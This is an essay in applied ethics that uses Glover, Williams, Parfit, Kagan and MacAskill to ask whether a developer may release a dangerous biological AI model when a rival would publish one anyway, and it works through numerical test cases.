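Glover's best-known example concerns differences too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later they want to do it again but have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have again lost their whole lunch, and each bandit has taken as many beans as before.

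Glover draws from this what he calls the principle of divisibility. If a harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable amount, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp line between two outcomes. In an election, for example, one more vote doesn't help a candidate who already has enough to win.

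A model release can resemble either case. If two groups have identical models, the first release makes the ability public and the second adds almost nothing, like a surplus vote. But successive models are rarely identical. A developer who dismisses the small risk its own model adds is reasoning like the bandits, and if many developers do this, the small increases that the *International AI Safety Report* warns about could add up.

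### Side effects and spirals

Glover thinks side effects often undermine the scientist's excuse that someone else would take the job. If the scientist refuses, he is free to do more useful research, which the person who takes the job might never have considered. His refusal may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep up a pretence that may spread to the rest of his life.

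He calls a side effect a spiral when the number of people doing something influences what others do, and the influence repeats. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, which attracts more votes. When people start selling a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell.

Spirals apply to model releases, because each open release makes the next one seem more normal. The independence premise concerns only one rival and one model, so this developer's decision may still influence another group deciding next year whether to publish a more dangerous model. The other side effects apply too. A developer that has published a dangerous model can't convincingly ask others to hold back, and its staff could have used the time to help DNA suppliers test their screening software.

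Glover accepts that side effects may instead favour taking the job if the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and is unlikely to find other work. An obscure research group likewise has less influence on the field than Google DeepMind.

Glover ends by suggesting that when the excuse is valid, it may be better not to say so publicly. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that people would use weak versions of the excuse to justify all sorts of bad behaviour. A developer who publicly defends a release by pointing to its rivals also gives those rivals the same defence, and may make them more likely to publish.

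### George and Jim

Bernard Williams thought that judging acts only by their outcomes leaves something out. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he describes two men who face a choice. George is a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An employer offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work more eagerly. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of the captives if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty.

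A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce overall, will conclude that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams doubts that George should take the job. He thinks Jim should probably shoot, but that this is not obvious. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from the same work, Williams objects that such calculations leave out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what other people do.

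If Jim refuses, it is still Pedro who decides to shoot. Williams says that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. A developer who says that a rival has left it no alternative makes a similar mistake. The rival's plans affect what withholding the model would achieve, but the developer still chooses whether to publish.

Williams's distinction gives little support to a developer who claims that only the person who misuses a model is responsible for the misuse. Williams accepts that Jim would bear some responsibility for the deaths if he refused, and a developer who publishes a model does more than refuse an offer, because it supplies the means of misuse.

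Glover replies that when someone refuses to do something wrong themselves, other people usually suffer for it. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. Williams's view also seems to assume that causing a harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm, which Glover doubts. Glover admires people who can't bring themselves to kill, but thinks an admirable trait can lead to a wrong decision.

His objection is much weaker against a developer with a close rival. The rival's model will soon provide the same benefits, so scientists lose little if this developer withholds its own. Refusing to release a model therefore harms other people least when a rival is about to publish, which is also when the argument for release seems most convincing.

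### Two fatal shots

An act can also seem wrong even though it changes nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If this excused one, it would excuse both, and nobody would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, and that the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

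Two developers who publish equally dangerous models on the same day are in much the same position as the two shooters.

In another of Parfit's cases, someone has tricked the victim into drinking a fatal poison. A second person can save somebody else's life only by doing something that will kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it. The poisoner alone is responsible for the death, because without the poison the second person would not have acted and the victim would have lived.

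The order of publication therefore matters. If a developer publishes first because it expects a rival to follow, the rival can no longer prevent the harm by holding back, and the two are jointly responsible. If the developer publishes only because the rival already has, the rival could have prevented the harm on its own, by not publishing. A developer that is sure its rival will publish soon loses little by waiting until then.

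Parfit also considers two people who each make the best choice given what the other does, but who could have done better together. He argues that each should persuade the other if possible. A developer can't persuade a rival that is determined to publish, but it has little reason to assume that its rival is determined if it has never contacted them.

*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) gives a different explanation of why such acts can be wrong. On this account, there is a reason against an act if it brings a bad outcome closer to happening, provided the outcome might not have happened. A rival might not release its model, for example because its funder objects or the model performs badly in tests. A developer that publishes first makes a dangerous model public even in those cases.

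### A small chance of making a large difference

Forecasts about rivals are rarely certain. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing, but the shopper has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, an average of one per purchase. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, the shopper should not buy the chicken, even though the purchase will probably make no difference.

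Kagan adds a complication much like the arrival premise. If 67 people buy chickens that day, even the fiftieth buyer, whose purchase triggers the second order, makes no difference, because the next buyer would have triggered it instead. Similarly, a developer who publishes the first dangerous model of its kind may only have made such a model available sooner. The difference the developer makes depends on the chance that nobody else would have published one, and on how long others would have taken.

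In Kagan's example, the small chance and the large harm balance because the butcher orders as many chickens as customers buy. They may not balance for biological models. A 1% chance that no rival would have published matters a great deal if the model could help cause a pandemic, but very little if the worst likely result is minor.

Kagan accepts that if the shopper knew for certain that the purchase would make no difference, a consequentialist would not object to it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others to eat chicken. By the same reasoning, a developer who knew that its release would change nothing would do no wrong. That is hard to reconcile with Parfit's two shooters, so people who care about consequences can disagree about whether release is wrong when a rival is certain to publish, though they have much less reason to disagree when the rival is only likely to.

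### A careful developer and a careless rival

A developer may also argue that its release would make things better, because the rival would be less careful. The best case for this is in William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), where he measures the difference a worker makes by subtracting what the worker's replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best candidate would have saved nine, the difference is one life a week.

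Subtracting the harm a replacement would have done can also favour taking a harmful job. MacAskill argues that an engineer who joins an oil company leaves nobody worse off if they cause lower carbon emissions than their replacement would have. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

MacAskill excludes contract killing and similar work from this defence of harmful jobs. He also requires a much larger benefit if the worker would do as much harm as the replacement but to different people. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, later gave the idea less weight, partly because a skilled job that someone turns down often goes unfilled. Similarly, if one group withholds a very large genome model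 that few others can afford to build, the others might not release a comparable one.

A more basic difference between jobs and models is that only one person can fill a job. A careful person who takes the job therefore keeps a careless one out, but a careful developer who releases a model leaves the rival free to publish as well. Releasing first helps only if it leads the rival to publish something safer or nothing at all. In that case the rival's decision depends on the developer's, so the developer cannot also rely on the premise that the two decisions are independent.

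Whether releasing first reduces harm depends on how likely it is to stop the rival and how well the safeguards work. Suppose the rival's careless model would cause 10 units of harm, and a safeguarded model that replaced it would cause 4. If the rival publishes anyway, the total is 11, because the safeguarded model causes 1 unit of harm before the rival's model arrives. Ignoring benefits, releasing first is then better than withholding if it has more than about a 14% chance of stopping the rival. If users can easily remove the safeguards, the safeguarded model might cause 9 units of harm alone, and both models together might cause 12. Releasing first would then need more than about a 67% chance of stopping the rival.

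This favours a hosted service over an open-weight release if the service meets the needs of people who would otherwise want the rival's model. DeepMind's website for AlphaFold 3 did not meet those needs.

A developer should also have evidence that the rival is careless. If two developers each assume the other is careless, both will hurry to publish first and have less time to build safeguards.

### Two test cases

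Suppose a model, if public, would cause 100 more deaths a year than it prevented, and a rival is certain to publish an equivalent tomorrow. Releasing the model today brings the harm forward by one day, which adds an average of 0.27 deaths. Glover and Kagan would count that day's harm and any side effects, and would object only if together they did more harm than good. On Parfit's view, the developer would share responsibility with the rival for all the harm that follows. Williams's view also gives the developer a reason not to be the one who publishes. The careful developer's argument doesn't help, because nothing will stop this rival.

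But none of these views gives the developer a good reason to publish today instead of waiting two days. By then the rival's model will be public, and the developer can compare the two directly. Scientists will get such a model one day later, and the developer will lose the credit for being first.

Now suppose the rival has a 60% chance of publishing within a year, is equally likely to do so at any point in that year, and is the only other group that might. If the developer withholds its model, an equivalent will be public for an average of 30% of the year, compared with the whole year if the developer releases its model today. Withholding therefore saves an average of 70 lives in the first year, even though the rival will probably publish. If the developer does release the model, there is a 40% chance that it will be public at the end of the year only because of that release.

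The disagreement between Kagan and Parfit hardly matters here, because the release makes a large difference on average. Glover and Kagan would both object to the release unless its side effects were very good, and Williams's view gives the developer another reason not to release the model.

A careful developer might still have a case for offering a hosted service. If it withholds the model, the rival's release causes an average of 30 deaths in the first year. Suppose a hosted service would itself cause ten deaths a year but would reduce the chance of the rival publishing from 60% to 20%. The average total would then be 20 deaths, so offering the service would be better. If the service reduced the chance only to 50%, the total would be 35, and withholding the model would be better.
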